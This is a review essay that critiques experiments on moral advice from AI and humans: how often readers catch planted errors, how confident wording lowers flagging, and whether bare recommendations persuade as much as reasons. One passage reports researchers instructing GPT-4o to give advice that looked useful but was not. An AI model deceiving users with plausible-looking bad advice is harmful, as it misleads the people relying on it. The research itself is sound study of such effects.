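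The popularity of the verdict also makes it harder to interpret the ratings of people who missed an error. They reported more agreement than people who caught it (4.08 against 3.30) and more trust (3.12 against 1.99), and their ratings were close to those for clean texts. Park and colleagues conclude that people who don't notice an error rely on the reasoning as if it had none.

But people missed errors more often when the verdict was popular, and popular verdicts get more agreement anyway. We can estimate how much this matters by assuming that noticing an error had no effect on agreement, so that people who caught the error and people who missed it had the same average agreement within each of the six flawed groups in the table. If the groups were equal in size, those who missed errors would still average 4.03 overall and those who caught them 3.33, because they had read different verdicts.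 That is nearly the whole reported gap. The same calculation for trust gives 2.77 and 2.24, about half the reported gap. So noticing an error may well reduce trust, but these figures give little reason to think that it reduces agreement with the verdict.

The study's figures for people who missed an error but still reported high agreement or trust are also hard to use. For omissions, the main text gives 27.5 per cent overall, but the appendix gives 42 per cent for popular verdicts and 35 per cent for unpopular ones. The overall figure should fall between those two.

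### Confident and hedged wording

The researchers also gave each text one of three tones. Hedged texts used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" or "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" or "it is evident that". The three versions hardly differed in length. Participants flagged 50.4 per cent of hedged texts, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Agreement and trust stayed about the same. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny and makes readers less sensitive to flaws.

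Readers may not have become less sensitive to errors, because these percentages seem to include clean texts. The paper describes them as averages across the three error types, but readers flagged those types about 58 per cent of the time on average, which is higher than the rate for any of the tones. Including the clean texts lowers the average to about 48 per cent, which fits the rates for the tones much better. Some of the drop under confident wording may therefore be a drop in false alarms.

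Park and colleagues report that confident wording lowered flagging for every type of error, by up to 10 points, with the largest effect for omissions. However, response bias alone can lower the hit rate. Suppose confident wording reduced the flagging of omissions from 40 to 30 per cent. If it also reduced the flagging of clean texts from 16 to 10 per cent, d′ would stay almost the same. With about 200 clean texts spread over three tones, that second drop amounts to only about four people, so the experiment was too small to tell a loss of sensitivity from a general reluctance to complain. A loss of sensitivity should also appear in the regression as an interaction between tone and error type, but the paper's results table gives only the overall effect of each.

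Some similar evidence comes from outside ethics. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system hedged its statements when it was uncertain. Hedging lowered acceptance of wrong statements from 57 to 41 per cent and of correct statements from 87 to 49 per cent. The result is only suggestive, because the system hedged just 13 correct statements and the drop for wrong statements was not statistically significant. We would expect this result if tone changes how willing people are to accept a statement, whether or not it is right.

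Even if the effect in the moral scenarios is only response bias, it is still a problem. Saying that an act is definitely wrong is a stronger claim than saying that it may be wrong, and is easier to fault, yet readers found fault with the confident texts less often. An adviser that always sounds certain would get fewer complaints about its bad reasoning, even from readers who were no worse at recognising it.

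### Language models as error detectors

Park and colleagues gave the same task to six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Like people, the models had most trouble with omissions, detecting 30 to 68 per cent of them, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions and 50 to 88 per cent of inventions. In five repeated tests on the same texts, the models flagged contradictions every time but flagged only 42 per cent of the omissions at least once.

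How well a model did depended heavily on which of three prompts the researchers used. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, as in the human study. In the taxonomy prompt, they defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. In the omission-targeted prompt, they also told the model to check whether a premise necessary for the verdict was missing.

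| Prompt | Clean texts flagged | Omissions flagged | d′ for omissions | d′ for contradictions | d′ for inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 2.90 | 3.17 |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The taxonomy prompt made the model much better at telling omissions from clean texts, raising its hit rate by 48 points without changing its false-alarm rate. The omission-targeted prompt mostly made the model more likely to report a problem, whether or not there was one. It produced the highest hit rate for omissions, 90 per cent, but the model also flagged half of the clean texts, so d′ was lower than with the taxonomy prompt.

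The taxonomy prompt had an advantage because the researchers kept only flawed texts in which a model judge could confirm the intended error, and the judge worked from the same list of error types as the prompt. The test was therefore less likely to include omissions that this kind of check tends to miss. The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it might be smaller for flaws that had not been filtered this way.

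The generic prompt allows a rough comparison with people, who answered the same question. The human crowd did better on omissions, with a d′ of 0.75 against the model's 0.35, about equally well on contradictions, and worse on inventions. Human readers did not get the definitions. If the definitions would have helped them as much as they helped the model, the vague question partly explains people's poor result on omissions, since "a factual or logical error" does not obviously cover something a text fails to mention. Park and colleagues also warn about relying on better prompts, because an operator can describe only the errors she already suspects.

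### Meaningless items in a test of moral judgment

Psychologists were planting defects in moral material long before chatbots. The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest introduced in 1974, presents moral dilemmas, such as whether a father should steal food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. People rate and rank a list of short considerations by their importance to the decision. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, every list includes some items that sound lofty and use complex language but mean essentially nothing. For Nadia's case, such an item might be "whether the essence of a promise precedes the totality of its circumstances."

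*DIT2* includes items that sound impressive but mean nothing, to catch people who are trying to fake a high score. Each real item is a fragment of a longer argument, and someone who does not understand that argument has no good way to tell the item from nonsense. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) expect honest respondents to give a low rating to any item that makes no sense to them and move on.

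Two features of the design would be useful in research on moral advice. Each person rates meaningful and meaningless items side by side, so a researcher can see whether that person distinguishes between them. And because the items do not recommend either course of action, a high rating for a meaningless item must come from something other than agreement with a verdict, such as the item's style.

But the test uses these items to decide whose answers to trust, not to measure how often people mistake polished language for reasons. Rest and colleagues report that under the original version of the test, checks for unreliable answers typically led researchers to discard more than 10 per cent of a sample, and they wonder whether that was too many. Discarding these people makes sense in a test of moral development, but in a study of moral advice it would remove some of the most important data, because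 the study needs to count people who are impressed by empty moral language.

People can also rate a meaningless item highly for a respectable reason. The items are deliberately incomplete, and Rest and colleagues say that people have to fill in the meaning from ideas they already have. A charitable reader might find a sensible thought about promises in the item I would call nonsense.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

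*Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers tested reviewers for the medical journal BMJ by planting nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the papers were previously published reports of clinical trials, with the authors' names and other identifying features removed. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and on average they found only 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

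Reviewers have to say what is wrong with a paper, so a hit is more informative than a "yes" in the moral scenarios. A participant in those scenarios who disliked the verdict could answer "yes" to a text with an omission and be credited with detecting the omission without having noticed it. But counting the errors that reviewers find doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which would require their comments on papers with no planted errors.

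The medical studies also have a good way to decide what counts as an omission. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* planted ten errors in each of five manuscripts by breaking published reporting guidelines, such as CONSORT, which lists what a report of a clinical trial must contain. If a manuscript lacks information that the guideline requires, there is little room to dispute the omission. Moral advice has no such guideline. The expert criteria in *MoReBench* come closest, but other researchers have challenged their coverage.

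### Omissions that readers can fill in

The lack of a guideline matters most for the finding that people missed about 60 per cent of omissions. Ordinary arguments often leave out steps, and logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. If an adviser tells Nadia that her neighbour turned down another lift because of her promise and would lose his appointment without her, most readers will work out that he has no other way to get there. Deleting that step makes the advice shorter but no worse, so a reader who answers that it contains no error is arguably right.

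Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found some missing steps too obvious to mention. Their results held up without the borderline omissions, which helps, but it is hard to agree on which omissions are borderline. Most disagreements between their annotators about the clean texts concerned possible omissions, as did most disagreements between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 60 per cent is therefore better understood as an upper limit on how often people overlooked a real gap in the reasoning.

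An experimenter could separate the two cases by asking readers, after they have judged the text, what unstated assumption it relies on. Readers who answer that the neighbour has no other transport have filled in the missing step, while those who have no answer have probably missed the gap. The experimenter could also leave out facts that even a charitable reader could not fill in. Nobody who read only the coast version of Nadia's advice would guess that the neighbour had turned down a lift. Readers who also knew the facts of her case could notice that the advice leaves this out, and adding it would undermine the advice instead of completing it.

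### Readers on the lookout for errors

Park and colleagues told participants, before they saw the text, that they would have to report whether they detected an error. This weakens their claim that the question captures spontaneous scrutiny in conditions resembling ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot for advice do not usually get such a warning, so they probably notice fewer flaws than these participants did.

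Expecting errors could raise readers' hit rate by making them read more carefully, which would improve their sensitivity, or just by making them more suspicious of everything. In language models, suspicion can rise alone. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models with nudges towards better or worse answers to moral questions. A prompt meant to make the models more resistant cut compliance with harmful nudges from 37.1 to 16.3 per cent, but it cut compliance with beneficial nudges almost as much, from 36.8 to 17.2 per cent. The models became harder to influence without getting better at telling good influence from bad. People may respond differently, which a study could test by warning only some readers about errors and comparing d′ between the groups.

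Experimenters can also manipulate suspicion directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well language models recognise AI-written text, and told the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI. This should change how readily a model answers "AI" but not how well it tells the two kinds of text apart, so a change in d′ would suggest that the measure does not work as intended. Telling human readers that 20 or 80 per cent of the moral advice contains an error would provide the same check.

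The order of the questions also creates a problem for the trust ratings. Participants rated their trust last, after saying whether they had found an error and how much they agreed with the verdict. Someone who has already reported an error may lower her trust rating to be consistent, and she might not have thought about errors at all if she hadn't been asked. A separate group that rated only agreement and trust would show whether planted errors reduce approval among readers who haven't been prompted to look for them.

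### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to see than the ones advisers make on their own. Park and colleagues created each contradiction by reversing one important sentence, so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning, which they left unchanged. A natural contradiction can be much harder to see, as when an adviser uses "fair" to mean equal treatment in one paragraph and treatment according to need in another. The researchers acknowledge that real model outputs can contain subtler and more mixed errors than theirs. Their detection rates for contradictions and inventions may therefore be too optimistic, and planting errors that vary in subtlety would show by how much.

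For omissions, the bias could go either way. The researchers deleted sentences that the verdict depended on, which should make the gaps easier to notice. But the reasoning was otherwise complete, so a reader could often use the remaining steps to reconstruct what was missing. When an adviser has never thought of a consideration, the rest of the advice contains no hint of it. The coast version has this kind of omission, so results for deleted steps may be a poor guide to how often people notice it.

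The alternative is to study errors that occur naturally, as research on peer review mostly does. Of the 22 randomised trials covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, 20 used manuscripts submitted in the usual way, and only two used manuscripts with added errors. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior reviewers with an online checklist detected inadequate reporting of real clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did. This suggests that telling people what to look for can help them find natural flaws as well as planted ones, although the reviewers' training may have contributed.

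If an experiment uses texts with natural flaws, someone must first establish which texts are flawed. A checklist makes that manageable for clinical trials. For moral advice, experts would have to agree on which considerations an adviser should have mentioned, and their disagreements would affect every hit and false alarm in the experiment. Planting the errors avoids most of this difficulty for contradictions and invented facts, because a checker can confirm them by comparing the text with itself or with the facts of the case. It helps much less with omissions, which were the most common errors Park and colleagues found in the models' unedited reasoning.

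## Advice given with good, bad or no reasons

To test whether reasons affect people's moral judgments, experimenters keep the recommendation the same, vary or remove the reasons for it, and measure how much the judgments change. Asking readers to look for errors shows only whether they can notice bad reasoning.

Nadia's adviser could tell her to keep her promise without giving a reason. He could also add a good reason, that her neighbour turned down a lift from his niece because of the promise, or a bad one, that her neighbour once lent her a ladder. If the good reason persuades readers no more than the bare recommendation does, the recommendation itself is probably persuading them, and they may be deferring to the adviser. If the bad reason persuades them less than no reason at all, they must at least be reading the reasons. Nobody has to agree on what Nadia should do, because every version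 gives the same advice.

### Contradictory advice on sacrificial dilemmas

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 US residents. Each participant then judged either diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one (the "switch" dilemma) or pushing a stranger into its path (the "bridge" dilemma). Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

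In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. In that dilemma, 63 per cent thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent when ChatGPT opposed it. For the moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

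These figures cover only the 767 participants who could later recall both what the advice was and who gave it. People who were influenced by the advice may have remembered it better, so the effect among all 1,851 participants could be smaller. The researchers asked for each judgment only once, after the advice, so they could compare groups but not observe changes in any individual's beliefs.

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, although only 67 per cent thought the same of the other participants. The 80 per cent figure could be about right. The difference between 63 and 25 per cent means that ChatGPT's advice determined the answer of at least 38 per cent of people in the bridge dilemma. But each of them would have given one of the two answers without advice, so the advice need have changed the answers of only about half of them,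 or 19 per cent of participants.

Participants' beliefs about how they would have judged without the advice provide better evidence. Krügel and colleagues inferred these hypothetical judgments by reversing the answers of those who said they would have judged differently. If people could subtract the influence of the advice, their hypothetical judgments would be the same whichever advice they had read. But these judgments still leaned towards the advice in both dilemmas and for both advisers, and in three of those four comparisons they leaned about as much as the actual judgments did. So even if the number of people who reported being influenced was accurate, they were often not the people the advice had influenced.

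People may be unusually easy to sway on sacrificial dilemmas. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up the experiment with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had much the same effect as an expert's, but it did not sway every decision, and it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to advice from either source, but trust in AI made no difference.

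All of this advice came with an argument. ChatGPT's arguments were well phrased but, in the researchers' view, not particularly deep. The experiment could not show whether the arguments made the advice more persuasive.

### The same advice without the argument

In May 2023 the same researchers took two of the earlier answers, one on each side, and made a second version of each by deleting the sentences that argued for the recommendation. They showed the bridge dilemma and one of the four texts to a new group, again attributing it to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. They analysed the 1,269 people who passed the same comprehension questions. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger:

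| Adviser | Argument | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The gap in the last column measures the influence of the advice. Averaged over the two advisers, it was 50 points with an argument and about 57 without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 16-point advantage for advice without an argument to a 3-point advantage for advice with one, so the arguments can't have added much.

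Krügel and colleagues also conclude that it did not matter who gave the advice, but this is less certain. The moral adviser's gap was larger than ChatGPT's in both experiments, by 17 points in the first (p = 0.054) and by about 10 in the second, which by a rough calculation is also borderline statistically significant. I suspect the label mattered somewhat in this dilemma, though much less than the advice itself. There was no sign of a difference in the switch dilemma.

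The arguments may have added nothing because readers already knew them. Readers don't need a chatbot to tell them that five lives outweigh one, which is the case for pushing the stranger, or that one shouldn't kill an innocent person, which is the case against. A recommendation without an argument might lead readers to reconsider these reasons, and those it persuaded would not simply be deferring to it. Removing the argument also shortened the text, which makes the recommendation harder to miss.

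The researchers instead favour the explanation that dilemmas are uncomfortable, so people accept any advice that offers a way out and afterwards persuade themselves that it was plausible. As evidence, they compared plausibility ratings from people who had followed the advice. When it came with an argument, these people rated the same advice at 4.31 out of 6 if it was attributed to ChatGPT and 3.79 if it was attributed to a moral adviser. They gave ChatGPT less moral authority, and the researchers think they compensated by finding its advice more plausible.

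People may instead have followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible. The researchers reject this because random assignment should have made the two groups alike, but they randomly assigned the whole sample, not the followers. If ChatGPT has little authority, people who doubt its advice will tend to ignore it, leaving followers who found it plausible. The ratings from the whole sample fit this explanation better. The same advice scored 3.95 from ChatGPT and 3.76 from the moral adviser, a much smaller difference than among followers. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, suggests only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

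### Advisers with good and bad records

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests, rather than dilemmas few people will ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. They first examined the adviser rather than the reasons. Deferring to someone usually means trusting them, so if people defer, a better adviser should persuade them more.

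In their first study, the advice was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or a philosopher. On a 100-point slider, people who read egoistic advice gave answers 13 to 15 points closer to the egoistic option than people who read altruistic advice. The label made no detectable difference, but given the uncertainty in the data, it could still have changed the influence of the advice by about 10 points in either direction, which is most of the effect.

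The second study is more convincing. The researchers told 490 people that they were testing an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first judged several dilemmas, including either the one about the uncle and the laptop or one about a used car. Then they asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on one of the other dilemmas. The researchers had instructed it to be useful to half the participants and to give the other half advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one person in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

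Finally, AdviceAI appeared to give advice on the laptop or the car, and participants judged that dilemma again. This advice was the sensible-sounding text from the first study, whatever AdviceAI had told them before. The researchers' regression implies these average movements, where positive numbers are towards the altruistic option:

| AdviceAI's record | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice |
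|---|---|---|
| Good | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Bad | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The difference between the two kinds of advice was 24 points when AdviceAI had a good record and 29 points when it had a bad one. At the 95 per cent level, a bad record could have reduced that difference by at most about 5 points, so it did little or no harm to AdviceAI's influence.

The researchers chose these two dilemmas because the advice on them had worked well in the first study. That is reasonable for studying what makes advice persuasive, but the size of the effect may not be typical.

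This result may show that people respond to reasons, since readers who weigh an argument for themselves can disregard a foolish adviser. But Landes and colleagues point out that readers may instead be deferring to any advice that looks competent, much as they might defer to a doctor's white coat, without being convinced by its reasons.

### Market opportunities and sentient laptops

The third study separates these explanations by changing the reasons. AdviceAI was helpful to all 663 participants until the final dilemma, and then it always recommended the egoistic option. GPT-4o had written three versions of that recommendation in advance. For the laptop, which the seller has promised to his uncle for $200 and could sell online for $300, they went like this:

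| Condition | How it begins | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | "Selling the laptop for $300 allows you to capitalize on a fair market opportunity" | The extra $100 could pay for technology or education, and the uncle will probably understand. |
| No reasons | A recommendation to choose the option "where you sell the laptop for more money" | A neutral description of the dilemma, which brings the text to a similar length. |
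| Bad reasons | Selling for $300 is "definitely the best option" because laptops can become sentient | The laptop might feel underappreciated at $200, aliens might abduct the seller to reward him, and squirrels predict that he will become a legend. |

The filler is a good idea. If the researchers had simply deleted the reasons, as in the bridge experiment, a difference between the first two conditions could have been due to length.

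The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the egoistic option, while the one with bad reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than no reasons, and the researchers conclude that people were deferring, though not blindly. They suggest that readers move towards whatever the system recommends if the advice "seems good enough", meaning that nothing in it is obviously wrong.

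The comparison between good reasons and none is the weak point, because a non-significant difference does not prove that the two had equal effects. The average judgment across both groups fell from 25.3 before the advice to 16.9 after it, a change of 8.4 points. The groups were about the same size and the group given no reasons moved 6.9 points, so the group given good reasons must have moved about 9.9. Good reasons therefore appear to have added about 3 points, though the reported statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 7. The reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the recommendation.

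To show that reasons hardly matter, the researchers would have needed to define a negligible difference in advance, such as 2 points, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. Given how much answers varied in this study, that would take several times as many participants. The bridge experiment comes closer to ruling out a useful contribution from reasons, but only for one very familiar dilemma.

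I also doubt that the "good" reasons were good, since they leave out the promise to the uncle. Landes and colleagues call them good only "prima facie", though they are better than the ones about squirrels. But if readers noticed that $100 is a poor reason for letting down an uncle, the reasons would have added little because people were paying attention to them. The altruistic advice in the earlier studies gave better reasons, since it discussed trust and keeping one's word. The researchers dropped it from the third study because egoistic advice had moved people further. But egoistic advice may have had a larger effect only because most people started on the altruistic side and so had more room to move toward egoism.

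The "no reasons" version has the opposite problem. The main reason to sell online is the higher price, and the filler mentions both prices. Readers of that version therefore had the recommendation and the main consideration in its favour, and lacked only an explanation of why $100 matters. As with the bridge, they could respond to the reason without the adviser presenting it as one. To remove the reasons properly, an experimenter would need a dilemma that omits the decisive fact. In Nadia's case, for example, participants might not know about the niece's lift until the adviser mentions it.

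Responses to the bad reasons show that people read the text and react to nonsense. A reader who rejects a sentient laptop might still accept the egoistic advice, the coast version of Nadia's advice, or the subtler flaws that experimenters have planted in moral reasoning. Nonsense may also turn readers against a recommendation. If a system that has been helpful all along offers only squirrels as a reason to sell to a stranger, a reader might infer that there is no better reason. That would be a fairly sensible explanation of why people moved the other way. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. Its size is also hard to determine, because people's judgments may drift a little when they are asked again, and no group judged the dilemma twice without advice.

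### When ratings change and persuasion does not

In all three studies, differences that had no detectable effect on participants' judgments still affected their ratings of the adviser. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. They rated the good AdviceAI far above the bad one (30.5 against 0.6 on a scale from −50 to 50), even after both had given the same final advice, and said they would be more willing to follow it. In the third study, they rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, and were more likely to say that its reasons had made them rethink their answer. In the bridge experiment, too, people found advice more plausible when it came with an argument but did not follow it more.

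Landes and colleagues infer that people's opinion of an adviser, or of its advice, has little or no effect on how far the advice persuades them, provided the advice is minimally competent. The second study supports this best, because the difference in ratings was so large and the estimate of persuasion was fairly precise. However, participants in that study rated AdviceAI as a whole, and someone can consistently believe that AdviceAI is a terrible adviser and that its advice on the laptop was fine. Participants' opinion of the system did improve sharply after the sensible advice, from −33.4 to 0.6 for the version with a bad record.

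In the third study, there may be no gap between ratings and persuasion. People said that good reasons made them rethink more, and their judgments moved about 3 points further, though not by enough to rule out chance. The same real difference can easily show up in answers to a direct question about the quality of reasons, which is a sensitive measure, but not on a slider about an uncle's laptop, which is a noisy one. The bad reasons made enough of a difference to lower both measures.

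Wolff, in a dissertation on AI and human moral advice, reports a closer connection. Participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. Their ratings of how helpful the advice was reliably predicted whether they changed their decision. But people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the advice helpful, so their ratings may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

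People might also use reasons to choose an adviser, even if the reasons don't change their judgment about a particular case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies this choice with AI advisers that differ in whether their decisions, and the values behind their reasoning, match the user's. In most experiments on moral advice, participants can't choose their adviser, so these experiments leave out one of the main ways a low rating could matter outside the laboratory.

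### Weak arguments and time to think

Many ordinary bad arguments fall between a decent argument and one involving a sentient laptop, and they are closer to what an unsound adviser would produce. Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested one in 2012. Their participants read about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people condemn this but find it hard to say why. All the participants then read an argument defending the siblings.

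The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved because the children of close relatives were less likely to survive. These siblings could not conceive a child, so that reason did not apply to them, and disgust was not enough to justify condemning them. The weak argument was that siblings love each other and sex is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between siblings would put more love in the world; that siblings would not be sexually compatible if they were not supposed to have sex; and that there is nothing wrong with trying something once.

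Some participants rated the siblings' behaviour immediately and others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had waited. The effect was small and the sample was 142 people from a Harvard study pool, but the result was encouraging because it suggested that people can tell better reasons from worse ones if they have time. If it holds, it also suggests a pessimistic reading of the experiments on AI advice, in which nobody had to stop and think.

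Two preregistered replications with larger samples did not find the original effect. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, by Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, describes the first, in which 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno read a Czech translation on their phones after lectures. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7, students who answered immediately gave an average rating of 2.52 after the strong argument and 2.37 after the weak one. Those who waited gave 2.37 and 2.23. The strong argument's advantage was about 0.15 points with or without the wait, and was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned a sample that would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original.

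*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports both replications. In the second, with 717 participants, the strong argument did have a significant but very small advantage, and the waiting time again made no difference to it. The paper concludes that the interaction between argument strength and time either does not exist or depends on the context or the people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two other failed attempts to replicate results from the 2012 paper. At least one concerned a different claim, that people make more utilitarian judgments after solving tricky reasoning puzzles.

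These results may not mean that argument quality is irrelevant. More than a third of the students in the first replication gave the siblings the lowest possible rating, and the average rating was well below the original study's. Sýkora and colleagues suggest that their students were less liberal and had firmer views on incest, and they recommend using a less controversial topic. Neither argument is likely to sway people who have already made up their minds. Nadia's problem would be a better test because many people could be persuaded of either answer.

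The two arguments also have slightly different conclusions. The weak one concludes that the siblings did nothing wrong, while the strong one concludes only that disgust can't justify the opposite view. Something else might justify it, such as a risk to their relationship, so a careful reader could fully accept the strong argument and keep her rating at 2. An experimenter who wants to vary only the quality of the reasons has to give both arguments the same conclusion, and should check that the better one, if sound, would justify a change in the rating.

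Even so, the weak argument is a better test item than the squirrels. It is an attempt at an argument, but it contains recognisable mistakes, such as inferring that it is permissible for siblings to have sex from the fact that they are able to. Replacing it with a much better argument hardly changed judgments among more than a thousand people.

### Whether it is reasonable to follow a bare recommendation

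If the recommendation sways people more than the reasons given for it, they may be making a mistake, but that depends on whether moral deference is a mistake. We defer to others on most subjects. An adviser who is usually right gives us evidence just by stating a conclusion, and following her is rational unless we have grounds to doubt her or this particular claim. Some writers on artificial moral advisers, including Eric Dietrich, apply this to ethics and welcome handing moral decisions to agents that make them better than we do. If Nadia takes her neighbour to his appointment, he gets there whether or not she understands why she should take him. She is also tired and wants to go to the coast, so a friend with nothing at stake might judge better than she can.

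Many philosophers resist this. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. There seems to be something odd about that belief, even if it is true, in a way that there isn't about taking a physicist's word on states of matter. Philosophers have proposed several explanations:

- Alison Hills argues that deference does not give us moral understanding. Somebody who defers may do the right thing this Saturday but be unable to explain it, or to work out what to do when the next promise becomes inconvenient.
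- Roger Crisp and Robert Howell think that it falls short of virtue, since a good person acts well because she sees what matters.
- For Iskra Fileva, the loss is partly other people's, because somebody who only defers contributes less to her community's moral thinking.
- Shannon Brick's objection is that a person who defers is not being true to herself.

These objections are mostly about what deference does to the person, and they do not show that her verdict is more likely to be wrong. They are also weaker when deference is partial. A person who moves 7 points on a 100-point slider because an adviser disagreed with her still relies mostly on her own judgment and gives another opinion a little weight, as we would normally expect from someone with an open mind.

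A more practical objection is that reliable moral advisers are hard to identify without an answer key. People can check a weather forecaster's record, but they would need moral judgment of their own to check a moral adviser's. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, so its recommendation was almost worthless as evidence. Each participant saw only one answer and had no way of knowing this, so their deference could still have been reasonable.

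People who weigh the reasons for themselves partly avoid this problem. Landes and colleagues point out that it then doesn't matter whether the adviser is honest or cares about the truth, because readers judge what it offers for themselves. But they can judge only the reasons they receive. Someone who carefully considers the coast version, and knows nothing else about the neighbour, will be misled even though every sentence in it is acceptable. So even independent-minded readers have to trust that the adviser has not left out anything important.

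Most participants in the third study said that AdviceAI's recommendation was not in itself a reason to change their answer, yet their answers shifted after a recommendation given without reasons. If they were deferring, they did so against their own stated standard. Deferring might still have been reasonable, because AdviceAI had just given them good advice on other problems, which is some evidence that its next recommendation would be good too. In the second study, AdviceAI had a terrible record with half the participants, but its final advice included reasons that they could assess for themselves. A defender of deference would not have to condemn either group. The hardest behaviour to defend would be following a recommendation without reasons from an adviser that had just given terrible advice, and none of these experiments included that case.

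## Expert judges, lay judges and the choice of standard

Before testing whether readers respond to good reasons, researchers must decide which reasons are good. Landes and colleagues could safely decide for themselves that an extra $100 is a better reason to sell a laptop than the predictions of squirrels, but most flaws in moral advice are more debatable. To decide, researchers have used the judgments of reader panels and philosophers, written criteria, and theories of moral development.

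### Three panels and a tie

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had three groups judge the same advice, some from Kwame Anthony Appiah's column and some written by GPT-4 in imitation of it. The groups were 100 people recruited through Prolific, 90 Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some members of each group rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. The others read both advisers' answers to a dilemma and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

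| Panel | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices won by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online participants had a statistically significant preference, but the expert panel was too small to show that experts judged differently from the public. Twelve experts made the 110 choices, and their preference rate of 55 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 46 to 65 per cent, which includes the public's 60 per cent.

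The similar scores don't show that the panels could detect flaws either. Suppose five of GPT-4's 20 answers and five of Appiah's contained equally serious errors. A panel that caught all ten would give the two advisers about the same average, and so would a panel that caught none. The researchers would have needed to know which answers were flawed to learn anything about detection from these averages.

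One GPT-4 reply that the paper reproduces has two flaws. It advises a man who has hidden from his spouse, a doctor, that a trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. When they met, he said he was a consultant, and he has often assured his spouse that they don't need to work because his income is secure. GPT-4 tells him that his secrecy denied his spouse the chance to decide how hard to work knowing there was a safety net, but he had told his spouse about the safety net, though not its source. GPT-4 also discusses at length how he withheld information but never mentions that he lied about his job. An expert who scored this reply 5 out of 7 may have missed both flaws, or may have noticed them and still found the reply useful.

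Terwiesch and Meincke anticipate the objection that random ratings would also have produced a tie. They answer that the online participants, who were the most likely to click at random, spent a median of 20 to 29 minutes on the task and were the only group with a significant preference. Nearly all the experts also wrote to them that it was hard to guess which answers came from AI. This is good evidence that the raters took the task seriously, but careful readers can still miss an omission.

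### Philosophers' answers before lay judges

Experts can also supply the reasoning instead of judging it. Kilov and colleagues compared answers from language models, members of the public and professional philosophers, with lay people as the judges.

In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public analysed 12 dilemmas from published research. Then 590 judges compared the answers in pairs, saying which was better at each of the five parts of moral reasoning that the researchers distinguish, from picking out relevant features to recognising missing information. The researchers analysed these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a score such that

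probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

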